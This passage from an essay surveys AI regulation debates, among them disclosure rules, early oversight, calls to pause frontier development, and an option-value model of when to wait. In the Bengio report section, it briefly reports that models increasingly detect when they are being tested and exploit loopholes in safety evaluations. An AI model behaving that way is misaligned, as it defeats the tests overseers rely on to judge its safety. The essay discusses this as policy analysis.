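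Casper and colleagues found that five of the paper's seventeen authors had ties to companies that AI regulation might affect, and that the paper did not disclose these ties. One was Meta's vice-president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI or data companies. The ties don't refute anything in the paper, but a legislator reading it would have wanted to know about them.

Since then the two camps have moved closer. Five of the seventeen later helped Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues write *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). By July 2025 all seventeen were urging governments to make major AI companies disclose more about their safety practices and to give legal protection to outside researchers who test models in good faith. They also acknowledged that the tobacco industry had exploited inconclusive studies to delay regulation.

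### Fifteen rules and seven governments

The critics of evidence-based policy thought the proposals of Bommasani and colleagues, such as a taxonomy of risks, were too vague for anyone to tell when they had been carried out. Their own list has fifteen items, none of which requires a government to decide beforehand which AI risks are real:

- The government sets up an institute to study AI risks and test systems.
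- Developers register their most advanced systems, whether or not they plan to release them, and describe each system's size and intended uses.
- They assess the risks themselves, have an independent party do it again, and write down how they plan to reduce the risks.
- They report on how people use the system after release, on their security, on their computing power, and on any procedure for shutting the system down.
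- The government sees these documents in full, the public sees an edited version, and courts may compare a defendant's documents with those of its competitors.
- Developers report serious incidents promptly, AI-generated content carries a label, and employees who report violations have legal protection.

Casper and colleagues checked seven governments against the list in February 2025. Added up, their verdicts come out like this:

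| Government | Fully in place | Partly in place | Only proposed | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

The United States, Canada and the United Kingdom each had an institute and almost nothing else. All three were therefore paying people to study AI risk without requiring developers to tell those people anything. The counts treat every item as equally important, though some surely matter more than others. They are also out of date, because California and New York have since passed transparency laws.

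No government had given courts the power to compare companies' documents. This item shows most clearly that Casper and colleagues want the paperwork to change how developers behave as well as inform the government. If a judge can compare a company's safety records with those of its rivals, carelessness will be easier to see, and every company has a reason to match the best practice in the industry.

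Developers could fairly object that this is more than a reporting duty. Casper and colleagues answer that process rules usually cost much less than substantive ones, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to the most burdensome practices, such as risk assessments. They concede that disclosure might be the first step towards heavier regulation, but only if the information persuades policymakers that it is necessary, and they argue that it would be strange to protect a democracy from learning about the products it uses.

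### Radical optionality

The most recent full statement of early oversight concedes a good deal more to research first. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to avoid restrictive rules for now, and to spend the time acquiring the staff, legal powers and information that they would need to regulate well at short notice. Christoph Winter directs the Institute for Law & AI, where Charlie Bullock is a research fellow. Their essay makes four assumptions:

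- There is a real possibility that somebody will develop transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what good or harm they will bring, or how society should handle them.
- A technology that powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
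- Building the institutions for that oversight takes years, so governments can't wait until the systems exist.

A preview page by Winter and Bullock includes a fifth assumption, that the benefits of transformative AI will likely outweigh its risks. The dated essay leaves it out, and the case for building capacity doesn't need it, since a pessimist has at least as much reason to want a competent regulator. But Winter and Bullock rely on something like it when they explain why restrictive rules should wait. They say nobody can calculate whether the benefits will exceed the risks. Instead they use the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually been good for society in the long run, which won't reassure anyone who thinks AI is an exception.

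Those who favor waiting also have reasons that don't depend on optimism. Governments have been bad at predicting technology and, as Ball also argued, early rules are hard to undo. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the legislature passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released one of the leading reasoning models, built on a model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would therefore let an agency define which models a law covers, because an agency can update a definition much faster than a legislature can.

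Most of the proposed measures are about information. Transparency requirements make a company publish information, while reporting requirements make it tell only the government and can cover trade secrets. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule for developers of the most advanced models, which by one estimate would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The companies asked for changes but did not oppose the idea. The government dropped the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

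Winter and Bullock want auditors to check whether companies have adequate safety policies and follow them. They also want federal protection for whistleblowers who report a serious danger, even if nobody has broken a law. They cite Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of unknown software flaws, to show why this matters. Releasing a model like that without warning would probably have been legal.

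The remaining measures would make the government more capable. It would test models, help companies guard them against theft by foreign states, share findings with allies, and keep a reserve of private experts for emergencies. Winter and Bullock also oppose any federal law that cancels state AI rules before Congress decides what should replace them.

"Radical" refers to the budget. They want governments to spend an "almost unlimited" amount of money and effort, and they argue that even a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted would be worth it, given what is at stake. The same reasoning would justify almost unlimited spending on alignment research, so it doesn't help a government with a finite budget decide which of the two to fund first.

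Winter and Bullock agree with Casper and colleagues about nearly everything in the immediate programme, but the two papers differ on restrictive rules. Winter and Bullock believe such rules are premature and reject any measure that would noticeably slow innovation. Casper and colleagues say only that ignorance might justify postponing them, and they are happy for disclosure to put legal pressure on developers in the meantime. Someone who wants restraint first could use Casper and colleagues' paper with few changes. Winter and Bullock tell such a person that a treaty banning advanced AI has no realistic chance of passing soon, and that the measures they propose are worth supporting while the campaign for it continues.

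In their plan, substantive rules could become necessary if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing, but they give no test for either condition. Without one, a government may not recognise when it needs to regulate. They do mention conditional rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs. Such rules would be close to the blueprint that Bommasani and colleagues asked for in 2024, but someone would still have to write them.

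They are more convincing when they warn that an unprepared government will regulate harshly and badly once it is frightened. The improvised licensing that Ball described in June 2026, two months after the essay appeared, fits this warning well.

Libertarians worry that a government with new powers will look for excuses to use them. Bullock (2026), writing in the newsletter AI Frontiers in July, admitted that he couldn't promise it wouldn't. But he expects companies to benefit from a competent regulator if the public one day demands rules in a hurry. He relies on elected politicians to supervise the agencies, and he leaves out new emergency powers because a government could use them against its opponents.

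### Rules that miss their target

A rule can be introduced early and cost little but still fail to do what it was meant to do. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) named this concern, and Guha and colleagues developed it in detail the following year. They borrow the idea from AI alignment, where a developer can give a system an objective that fails to capture what people want. A legislature can make the same mistake when it writes a law.

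Guha and colleagues divide the problem in two. One part is regulatory mismatch, in which people comply with a rule but the harm continues. Suppose a government restricts large language models to stop terrorists from making a virus. Guha and colleagues compared ChatGPT's pointers on making a virus with what anyone can read on Wikipedia and found them substantially similar. Inspecting the laboratories that might manufacture a pathogen could do more good. The example is dated because language models have become much more capable since that comparison, but regulators still have to decide where to intervene.

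A value conflict arises when a rule serves one goal at the expense of another. To find out whether an algorithm treats black and white applicants differently, an agency needs to know each applicant's race, but privacy law discourages it from collecting that information. When the US government ordered its agencies to assess how fairly they treated different groups, 21 of 25 reported that data problems hindered the work.

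Disclosure rules also have problems. Some require information that nobody has, such as an explanation of why a large model gave a particular answer, or a forecast of all of a project's effects. Others are too burdensome. If a company must complete a long form for every new version of a model, it will be slower to release versions that fix faults. Compliance is harder for small companies than for big ones, and Guha and colleagues point out that a sufficiently expensive disclosure rule works like a licensing requirement.

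The reply about voluntary commitments applies only to a handful of rich companies that already do most of the required work, and to requests for documents that already exist, such as test results or security policies. It doesn't help with forecasts, because a developer that has to predict every risk of a new system will produce either guesses or boilerplate.

Even accurate documents are no use to an agency that can't judge them. Guha and colleagues describe a 2020 executive order that told US federal agencies to publish lists of the AI systems they used. At most half of the agencies known to use AI published one. Customs and Border Protection at first left out its software for scanning travellers' faces because it did not count that software as AI. These public bodies were answering a simple question from their own government, and a private company with something to hide would presumably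 do worse. An agency would need auditors or informants to notice.

*White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, asks how officials could certify a model as safe when developers with full access to it cannot predict or eliminate its failures. This is a serious objection to requiring approval before release, but a much weaker one to reporting requirements.

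Guha and colleagues themselves recommend something close to early oversight. They oppose a single AI regulator, since at least eight federal agencies already have some authority over AI. But they want developers to report harmful incidents, as drug companies and airlines do, because a reporting system takes little expertise to set up and shows officials which harms are actually occurring. They also want independent auditors to check companies' claims, under a public body like the one that supervises the auditors of American corporations. They warn that AI auditing still has few professional standards and no settled way to keep auditors independent of the companies they inspect.

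Winter and Bullock see the lack of expertise as a reason to begin oversight early. In their view, an agency learns to handle sensitive technical information through practice, and one that starts only when the danger is obvious will make its beginner's mistakes at the worst time. That is plausible, but it depends on hiring people whom AI companies also want, sometimes at many times a government salary. Britain has gone furthest, giving its AI Security Institute roughly ten times the funding of the American equivalent and setting it targets for recruiting researchers from the leading laboratories. As of February 2025, however, no law required those laboratories to report anything to the institute.

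## The case for slowing development first

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants the kind of treaty against advanced AI that Winter and Bullock consider unrealistic. It agrees that such a treaty is unlikely, but it thinks the safety research is even less likely to be completed in time.

### MIRI's change of mind

In 2015, Soares compared alignment research with nuclear containment. He had just begun to run MIRI, a Berkeley nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. It concentrated on theory from 2013, and in 2017 it began a new research push that relied more on engineering.

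In December 2020 Soares wrote that this push had "largely failed". He meant that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Their loss of hope doesn't prove that the approach can't work, and it is little evidence about approaches MIRI had not tried. Fox thought policymakers would at least learn something from a failed research effort, but a legislator could not have concluded much from this one.

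MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans, and in 2023 it changed its strategy to put policy first (MIRI, 2024). It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand such systems far better and can keep them away from reckless actors. Public communication would support that aim, and technical research would continue at a lower priority.

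One reason was that MIRI's staff had become more pessimistic about research. They thought that humanity knew vastly less about alignment than it needed to, and that most researchers in the field were working on side issues or assuming away the main difficulty. Some of them had also found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they expected. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median forecast was that human-level AI was nine years away.

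The other reason was that people outside the field had begun to listen. Yudkowsky called in TIME for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and for a week his article was the magazine's most-visited page. At a Senate forum that autumn, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. MIRI had previously considered an international agreement so difficult that a technical solution looked more hopeful. It now thought an agreement was the more hopeful option, but still wrote that such policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us".

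MIRI thought alignment research and a treaty were both unlikely to succeed, so pointing out that a treaty is unlikely does not refute its case for pursuing one. A critic would have to show that research has better prospects than MIRI thinks, or that campaigning for a treaty does some harm.

A reader of the announcement tried the first of these. The reader estimated that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever come up with an original approach to alignment, which is too few to conclude much from their failure. Physicists spent decades searching for the ether before Einstein showed that they did not need it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks alignment is impossible, but it is less helpful to a government, which can't plan on a similar breakthrough within nine years. Another commenter, who referred to MIRI as "us", admitted that they would be much less keen on government intervention if alignment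 could be solved in time.

Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, dissented in a footnote to the announcement. She did not expect much success with regulation within one to three years, and she thought MIRI was better suited to research than to public argument. She wanted it to work out how safety standards could use measurements that regulators can trust. Like Ball, she thought regulators lacked knowledge that research could supply, but she wanted the research to help with regulation rather than postpone it.

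### What MIRI asked the Senate for

Bourgon (2023), MIRI's chief executive, told senators at that forum in his *Written statement* that humanity was "nowhere near solving" alignment. He hoped that a large research effort would succeed eventually, but thought it might take generations. If developers built smarter-than-human AI before then, he thought human extinction was the most likely result. His estimate is decades longer than the nine-year forecast, and extra funding would close that gap only if more researchers could shorten the work by that much.

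Some of his requests were close to early oversight. He wanted developers to test their systems for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the government's new AI Safety Institute. He also noticed a flaw in requiring only reporting. President Biden's executive order clearly required developers to report the results of any tests they ran, but did not as clearly require them to run any, so a company that feared what it might find could stop testing. Casper and colleagues later described a similar incentive not to keep records.

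He called for stronger follow-up measures than the supporters of early oversight did. He proposed a new office to license the most advanced development, and he wanted the AI Safety Institute to be able to stop a project if the reports revealed a national emergency. He also wanted the United States to lead a coalition of countries that agreed not to build smarter-than-human AI until there was a broad scientific consensus that it was safe. Members would use export controls to keep advanced chips from non-members.

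The plan relies on chips because developers need a great many to train an advanced system, and they are hard to obtain. Bourgon asked Congress for a register of where advanced chips are, who owns them and what they are for. He also wanted governments to explore confining the most advanced hardware to a limited number of large computing centres, all under the same monitoring, with no exceptions for governments or armies. If governments refused to halt development now, MIRI's fallback was an "off switch", the legal and technical means to halt it later.

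A halt has the advantage that a government can order one without knowing which safety measures work, but it will need to know before it can lift the halt. MIRI conceded that regulators may have trouble telling when it is safe to go on. Soares suggested avoiding the question by improving human intelligence. He and Yudkowsky thought people at their present level of ability should leave alignment to smarter successors. Few legislators would vote for a pause on those terms. MIRI had also moved far from its earlier view that donors should simply fund several research teams.

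### Carlsmith on time and brakes

Few people share MIRI's confidence that research will fail, but the case for slowing down does not require it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, made a more general version in March 2026. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, divides safe development into three abilities:

- Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely.
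- Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step would be.
- Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

Suppose developers are one year away from the next level of capability, but making that level safe will take three years. Alignment research can speed up the safety work and restraint can delay the new capability, but together they must close a two-year gap. Without risk evaluation, nobody knows whether there is a gap or how large it is. Anyone who expects alignment research to be quick will see little need for restraint, while MIRI's estimates imply that a great deal is needed.

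AI systems could speed up alignment research, which Carlsmith considers very important because human alignment researchers are scarce and slow. This also weakens Bourgon's estimate, since machines might need much less time for work that would take people generations. But even if AI can do very hard mathematics, that may not carry over to alignment, because checking a proof is much easier than checking whether a plan for controlling a smarter system will work. Carlsmith also points out that even AIs doing the research would need enough time.

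Carlsmith thinks opponents of restraint often avoid its basic logic. If they admit that in some cases humanity could survive only by slowing down, and still refuse to prepare for it, then in those cases "our plan is to die". This criticism is harsh on people who would slow down if they could but expect the attempt to fail or to cause a different disaster, a worry Carlsmith takes seriously. He is more confident about giving governments the option of restraint, which he calls "building the brakes", than about any particular way of using it.

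His main practical worry is that governments can count chips but can't easily watch people think of better algorithms. Suppose a hidden project has 1% of the computing power needed for a forbidden training run, and better algorithms cut the requirement by two-thirds each year. The project could do the run in a little over four years. If the requirement fell by 90% each year, it would take two years. A ban enforced through chips therefore weakens over time unless it also slows research on algorithms.

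Letting development resume is also difficult. Carlsmith calls a simple halt "red-lighting" and the approval of further steps "green-lighting". An international body that approves new systems would have to examine them, which may be hard to do without making rival countries share algorithms and other secrets. Governments could agree on the halt first and leave approval for later, but they will need an approval procedure quite soon if hidden projects keep the halt from lasting long.

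Carlsmith also lists ways restraint could make things worse. An international regime might concentrate power in very few hands, or cautious countries might give up their lead to authoritarian ones. A clumsy attempt could provoke a backlash without improving safety. Progress could also build up during a pause and then reach society all at once. He still thinks people should try hard to gain some ability to slow development, though he is fairly pessimistic about domestic regulation and even more pessimistic about international agreements.

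### Grace on too much regulation and too little

Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, thinks people worried about AI have been too quick to dismiss the idea of slowing its development. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) describes colleagues who were willing to spend 15 years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, but thought it delusional to try to persuade large numbers of people not to build a dangerous one. She objected that people greeted enormous technical obstacles with enthusiasm but treated political ones as a reason to stop thinking. She did not claim to know that slowing AI would work.

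She answered the view that technology is unstoppable by listing valuable technologies that people have held back for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. Cloning is perhaps her best example, because countries have barely pursued it even though they have no explicit agreement against it and it might give them an advantage over their rivals. Nuclear weapons, also on her list, are a weaker example because several countries raced to build them.

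Another of her examples shows that restraint can do harm. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Nobody knows how many of them an earlier vaccine would have saved, but Ball could use the case as evidence that bad rules last for decades.

In *Live disagreements with people around me* (November 2026), Grace argued that the stakes of overregulating AI are "minuscule" beside those of underregulating it. She argued that badly designed rules will very often just slow development more than intended. She also thought there was little risk that society would stop development and then fail to restart it for an extremely long time. She compared people who worry about this to someone on fire who refuses to let others put him out in case he can never get warm again.

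If a pause really is temporary, her comparison is convincing for anyone who cares about future generations. They would receive the benefits of AI a few years late, whereas extinction would deprive them of everything. The choice is closer for someone who cares only about people alive today, because some of them would die before a delayed cure arrived. Grace had mentioned in 2022 that this motive might be tempting people to hurry.

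In a pseudonymous reply, *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) rejects her assumption that society could restart. wolajacy argues that progress depends on huge investment, that a pause would scare investors away, and that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Investors do scare easily, but wolajacy also expects chips to keep improving without the boom, which would make AI cheaper to build each year. That suggests a pause would lead to a slow, expensive restart rather than a permanent end to development.

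Grace's argument is weaker if a bad rule slows only the most careful companies or countries, because the less careful ones would then get ahead and humanity might gain almost no time. In her 2022 essay, she attributes this objection to the blogger Scott Alexander. Four years later, people who all wanted a pause disagreed about it.

### What to do if no pause comes

In 2015 Alexander thought that both sides of the AI debate wanted a few bright people to begin preliminary work, without a ban. By October 2026 he wanted a global pause, but in *Against SURA* he criticised some of the people campaigning for one. SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", is his name for the view that companies worried about alignment must stop building advanced AI even if their rivals continue, that employees who share the worry should quit, and that a worried country should restrict AI alone if necessary.

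Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, summarises Alexander's reasoning. Plan A is a global pause, which Alexander thinks is best but unlikely. Under Plan C, the fallback, the companies that take alignment most seriously would get as far ahead as they can, stop just before their systems become too dangerous, and use their lead to do alignment research. They would release the result just before less careful rivals caught up. Alexander fears that SURA would remove the companies and researchers that this plan needs.

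Some invented numbers can illustrate the disagreement. Suppose a global pause has a 20% chance of happening and leads to a good outcome 80% of the time, while without one, Plan C succeeds 30% of the time. The overall chance of a good outcome is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 40%, and more than half of it comes from Plan C. If a campaign for unilateral stopping raises the chance of a pause to 25% but cuts Plan C's success rate to 20%, the overall chance falls to 35%, so the campaign does harm.

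Someone closer to MIRI might give Plan C only a 2% chance of success, and 1% after the campaign. On those figures, the same campaign raises the total from about 18% to 21%. So two people can agree about the value of a pause and still disagree about unilateral stopping, if one thinks a short burst of research could work. Alexander thinks the campaign would make even a global pause less likely, while Mowshowitz expects reasonable versions to help both plans, though he isn't sure about Plan C.

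Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, objected to Plan C on moral grounds. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he argued that it amounts to the same thing as the openly nationalistic case for winning the race, because in both, people decide that they are the good guys and must therefore build the dangerous technology before anyone worse does. He reminded Alexander that Alexander's own essays from the 2010s favoured methods that work better for people who are right, such as honest debate, over methods that work equally well for anyone. Every company in a race can tell itself that it is the responsible one. Buterin, who claimed only medium confidence in his views, thought Alexander's circle had stopped seeking broad coalitions and begun to rely on small ones.

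Alexander replied that he does want a bargain. His first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. But he denied that the better side should surrender if bargaining fails. He would not ask good soldiers to desert the Ukrainian army because war is evil, or ask one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

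In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Pace (2026) quotes this reply and offers different comparisons. In one, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens prepares to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace doubts that the government should reward the citizens.

Alexander's comparison with Ukraine works only if the leading company can make its system safe in the time it has. Winning would not endanger Ukraine, but a careful company that wins the AI race might still destroy everyone, including itself. Even if the company could make its system safe, Buterin's objection would still hold, because a handful of people would have made a huge decision for everyone else.

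There may be very little time for alignment research. In the pseudonymous critique *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) estimates that Anthropic would have a lead of less than a month to spend on alignment. That is very little time if the research takes years, let alone generations.

*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes an option between surrender and Plan C. A leading company would stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller-scale capability research. It would move the staff to alignment and products, and invite others to join. If nobody did, it would resume the paused work. This avoids most of Alexander's objection, since the company keeps its researchers and gives up only part of its lead. But the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were responding, and Irving thinks companies seldom act on such evidence.

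### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic, a leading AI company, slowed down slightly while this debate was still going on. On 30 November 2026 its head, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Amodei said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

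Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research. It had separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. Holding back a release protects the public from misuse, but a company can still use the model internally to build the next one.

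*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. That is roughly 8 to 12 hours for each week that Anthropic waits. If a longer delay worked at the same rate, which is far from certain, a full year would postpone them by two and a half to four weeks.

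This estimate is good evidence that one company can't gain much time by itself, though it comes from a model, not observation. Rivals can keep training, and the company's own smaller experiments continue to produce ideas for its next large run. The estimate leaves out two possible benefits. Anthropic's safety staff get six weeks rather than three days before the next big run, and may use that time well. Other companies might also follow, which Irving's plan depends on. Six weeks gives them little time to respond, but the delay at least shows that a leading company can postpone a training run without being forced to by an accident.

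The political scientist David Karpf had already doubted that companies would do much more than this voluntarily. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a reply to Amodei's first essay on the subject in September, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition can worsen AI's harms. But he noted that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Amodei had compared outside monitoring of his company by the evaluation group METR to bank supervision. Karpf answered that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

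Protesters outside Anthropic's San Francisco offices on 19 November mainly wanted the government to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, according to *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)* (Raemon, 2026). Failing that, they wanted a voluntary halt by the companies. A law would bind every American developer at once, which Anthropic's delay could not do, but developers in other countries could continue unless their governments agreed to stop them too.

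## When waiting to regulate pays

An AI rule can reasonably be called premature if society would do better, on average, by waiting for research before deciding whether to adopt it. That depends on how likely the danger is, how much harm it would do, how well a rule written today would work, and how likely research is to produce an answer before the harm occurs. Nobody can measure these precisely for advanced AI, but people who disagree about a rule can at least find out which of these four things they disagree about.

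### Too early and too late

In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) called this problem the "dilemma of control", and it is now usually named after him. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know what those effects are while they can still change the technology, and they seldom do. Early on, they could change it fairly easily, but they know too little about its effects to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, so much of the economy depends on the technology that it is hard to change.

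*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, blames this loss of control on the groups that gather around a technology and want it to continue. Hickenlooper and Fox had the same worry about AI companies.

Collingridge wanted people to accept their ignorance and prefer decisions they could easily reverse or correct once they discovered a mistake, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. This advice applies to rules as well as technologies. Winter and Bullock follow it when they leave legal definitions to an agency. A company can likewise withdraw a model more easily if only a few customers have it than if it is built into every hospital.

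The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) calls the AI version of the problem the "evidence dilemma". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, chaired the 96 experts who contributed to this review of the science. If governments act on limited evidence, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary. But if they wait for stronger evidence and AI suddenly becomes much more capable, they may be unprepared, or it may be too late to reduce the risk at all.

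The experts saw an example of this between 5 December 2024, when they stopped writing, and January, when the review came out. OpenAI announced test results for its o3 model, which did far better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming and scientific reasoning. It also did well on a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio had until recently thought out of reach. He added a note asking readers to bear in mind that AI had become more capable since the experts assessed its risks.

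Collingridge worried that society would lose its power to change a technology while still learning about it. The evidence dilemma adds two dangers. Harm may come before society has learned enough, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. The training-compute thresholds that Bommasani and colleagues questioned are an example. Developers have since found that they can improve a model by letting it compute for longer when answering a question, and such a threshold may miss that improvement.

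Collingridge's dilemma also depends on people learning about a technology over time, but they may not learn fast enough to keep up with AI. Bengio and colleagues found that reliable safety testing before release had become harder over the previous year, because models more often detected that they were being tested or found loopholes in the tests. Few outsiders can repeat the developers' work because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A government that simply waits two years could know less about the newest systems then than it knows about today's systems now.

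### The value of keeping a decision open

Economists use the term option value for the benefit of waiting to learn more before making a decision that is hard to reverse. A homeowner who suspects that the foundations are bad will usually wait for a surveyor before paying for major repairs. Unless the house might collapse before the surveyor comes, waiting makes sense because the survey could change the decision and the homeowner can't get the money back once it is spent.

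Ball's fear that early rules will last for decades is an argument from option value. A government that waits can still regulate next year, but it may be unable to undo a bad rule. Supporters of restraint first can make the same argument about the technology, since a country that holds back can usually speed up later but may be unable to undo what it has released. Both arguments are correct. A catastrophe would be harder to undo than either a bad rule or a dangerous system, and which argument matters more depends on which of those two would be harder to undo.

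Option value therefore favours waiting to regulate only if the knowledge arrives before irreversible harm does and while the government can still act on it. Collingridge worried that by then the government might be unable to act.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new kind of AI system is dangerous, and that a dangerous system would cost society 100 if left uncontrolled. A rule costs 10. With probability q, research will show in time whether the system is dangerous and provide a control that works.

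If the government waits, one of two things happens:

- The research succeeds, and the government pays for a rule only if the danger is real. Its average cost is 0.2 × 10, or 2.
- The research fails, and society is left with the danger. The average cost is 0.2 × 100, or 20.

Weighting these by their probabilities gives 2q + 20(1 − q), or 20 − 18q.

A rule passed today that removes the danger completely costs 10 in total. Waiting costs less only if 20 − 18q is less than 10, so q must exceed 5/9, or about 56%. Anyone who calls this rule premature is therefore claiming that research is more likely than not to succeed in time.

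Supporters of doing research first would reply that nobody can write such a rule yet. Suppose instead that today's rule removes only half the danger and that nobody corrects it later. The rule costs society 10 and leaves an average loss of 10. The total of 20 is no better than doing nothing, so waiting is the better choice for any q above zero. The argument for delay therefore relies heavily on the claim that useful rules require technical knowledge. If that claim is true, even a small chance of successful research can justify waiting.

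It also depends on the size of the danger. If the harm would cost 1,000 instead of 100, the half-effective rule costs 10 + 100, or 110, while waiting costs 200 − 198q. The results for all four cases are:

| Cost of the danger | What a rule does now | Average cost of the rule and remaining danger | Waiting is better if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Removes all of it | 10 | 56% |
| 100 | Removes half of it | 20 | 0% |
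| 1,000 | Removes all of it | 10 | 96% |
| 1,000 | Removes half of it | 110 | 45% |

With the larger danger, a clumsy rule is worth having unless research has a fairly good chance of success. This is roughly why Grace, who compares the harm of overregulation with that of extinction, worries so little about badly designed rules. Ball could reply that the harm from a bad rule may be far greater than 10, for example if it blocks a valuable medical technology for decades. Grace and Ball disagree about the size of the harms as well as about q.

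It is easy to overestimate q because it depends on several steps all succeeding. Researchers have to find the answer, legislators have to believe them, and the law has to take effect before the harm. If each step has an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones succeeded, q is about 51%. That is too low to justify waiting when a fully effective rule is available.

### Making waiting safer

In the original example, each increase of ten percentage points in q reduces the loss from waiting by 1.8. A government that has decided to wait should therefore look for cheap ways to raise q.

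Suppose q is 0.3, so that waiting costs 14.6. A disclosure rule that costs 1 gives researchers information they would otherwise lack and raises q to 0.5. Waiting then costs 11, for a total of 12 with the rule. Society saves 2.6 on average, even though the rule does not directly make any system safer. Raising q by just six percentage points would be enough to offset the rule's cost.

Casper and colleagues make a similar point when they say that regulation should first help people identify and study the risks. It is uncertain how much a real disclosure rule would raise q. Governments in China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce such measures, but these were too new for Bengio and colleagues to say how useful they would be. A fully effective rule, if somebody could write one, would still be better than disclosure, by 12 to 10.

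Research funding can also raise q by paying more people to look for the answer and try different approaches. In the example, a research programme that costs 1 and raises q from 0.3 to 0.5 is exactly as valuable as the disclosure rule. Slower development gives researchers more time, but it also delays the benefits of AI, and that loss is probably larger than the cost of the programme. If the loss is 5, slowing development has to raise q by about 28 percentage points to be worthwhile.

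Research first, early oversight and restraint first are therefore partly competing proposals for raising the same probability. A government can adopt more than one, and they may well work better together, because researchers can do more with information from companies and extra time does little good if nobody uses it for research.

### Learning from time and learning from use

The worked example takes q as given, but economists have modeled where the knowledge comes from. Their models are about how fast to use or expand a risky technology rather than whether to fund alignment research, but they show that the way people learn matters a great deal.

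In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy with many sectors, where each can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be harmless. If it isn't, people will learn this from a disaster at some unknown date, and some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. The damage grows as the technology improves, because people can do more harm by misusing a more capable system.

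In this model, society learns only from the passage of time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one will ever happen. In the numerical example, that chance starts at 20%, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. The odds therefore shrink at a steady rate of 5% a year. The chance is about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40.

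For each sector, a planner who cares about the whole of society compares the immediate gain from switching with the expected loss. That loss depends on the chance of a disaster, the chance of being unable to switch back (half, in the example) and the size of the damage. The least dangerous sectors switch first, and the others follow as the planner becomes more confident. The best path starts slowly and speeds up later.

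A technology that grows faster can deserve a slower introduction. In the example, the old technology grows by 2% a year. If the new one grows by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years, but if it grows by 3.8%, adoption should take almost 60. Faster growth makes a possible disaster more damaging. It also makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters less. This result holds only when the damage from a disaster would exceed the technology's benefits. In sectors where a disaster would do little damage, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

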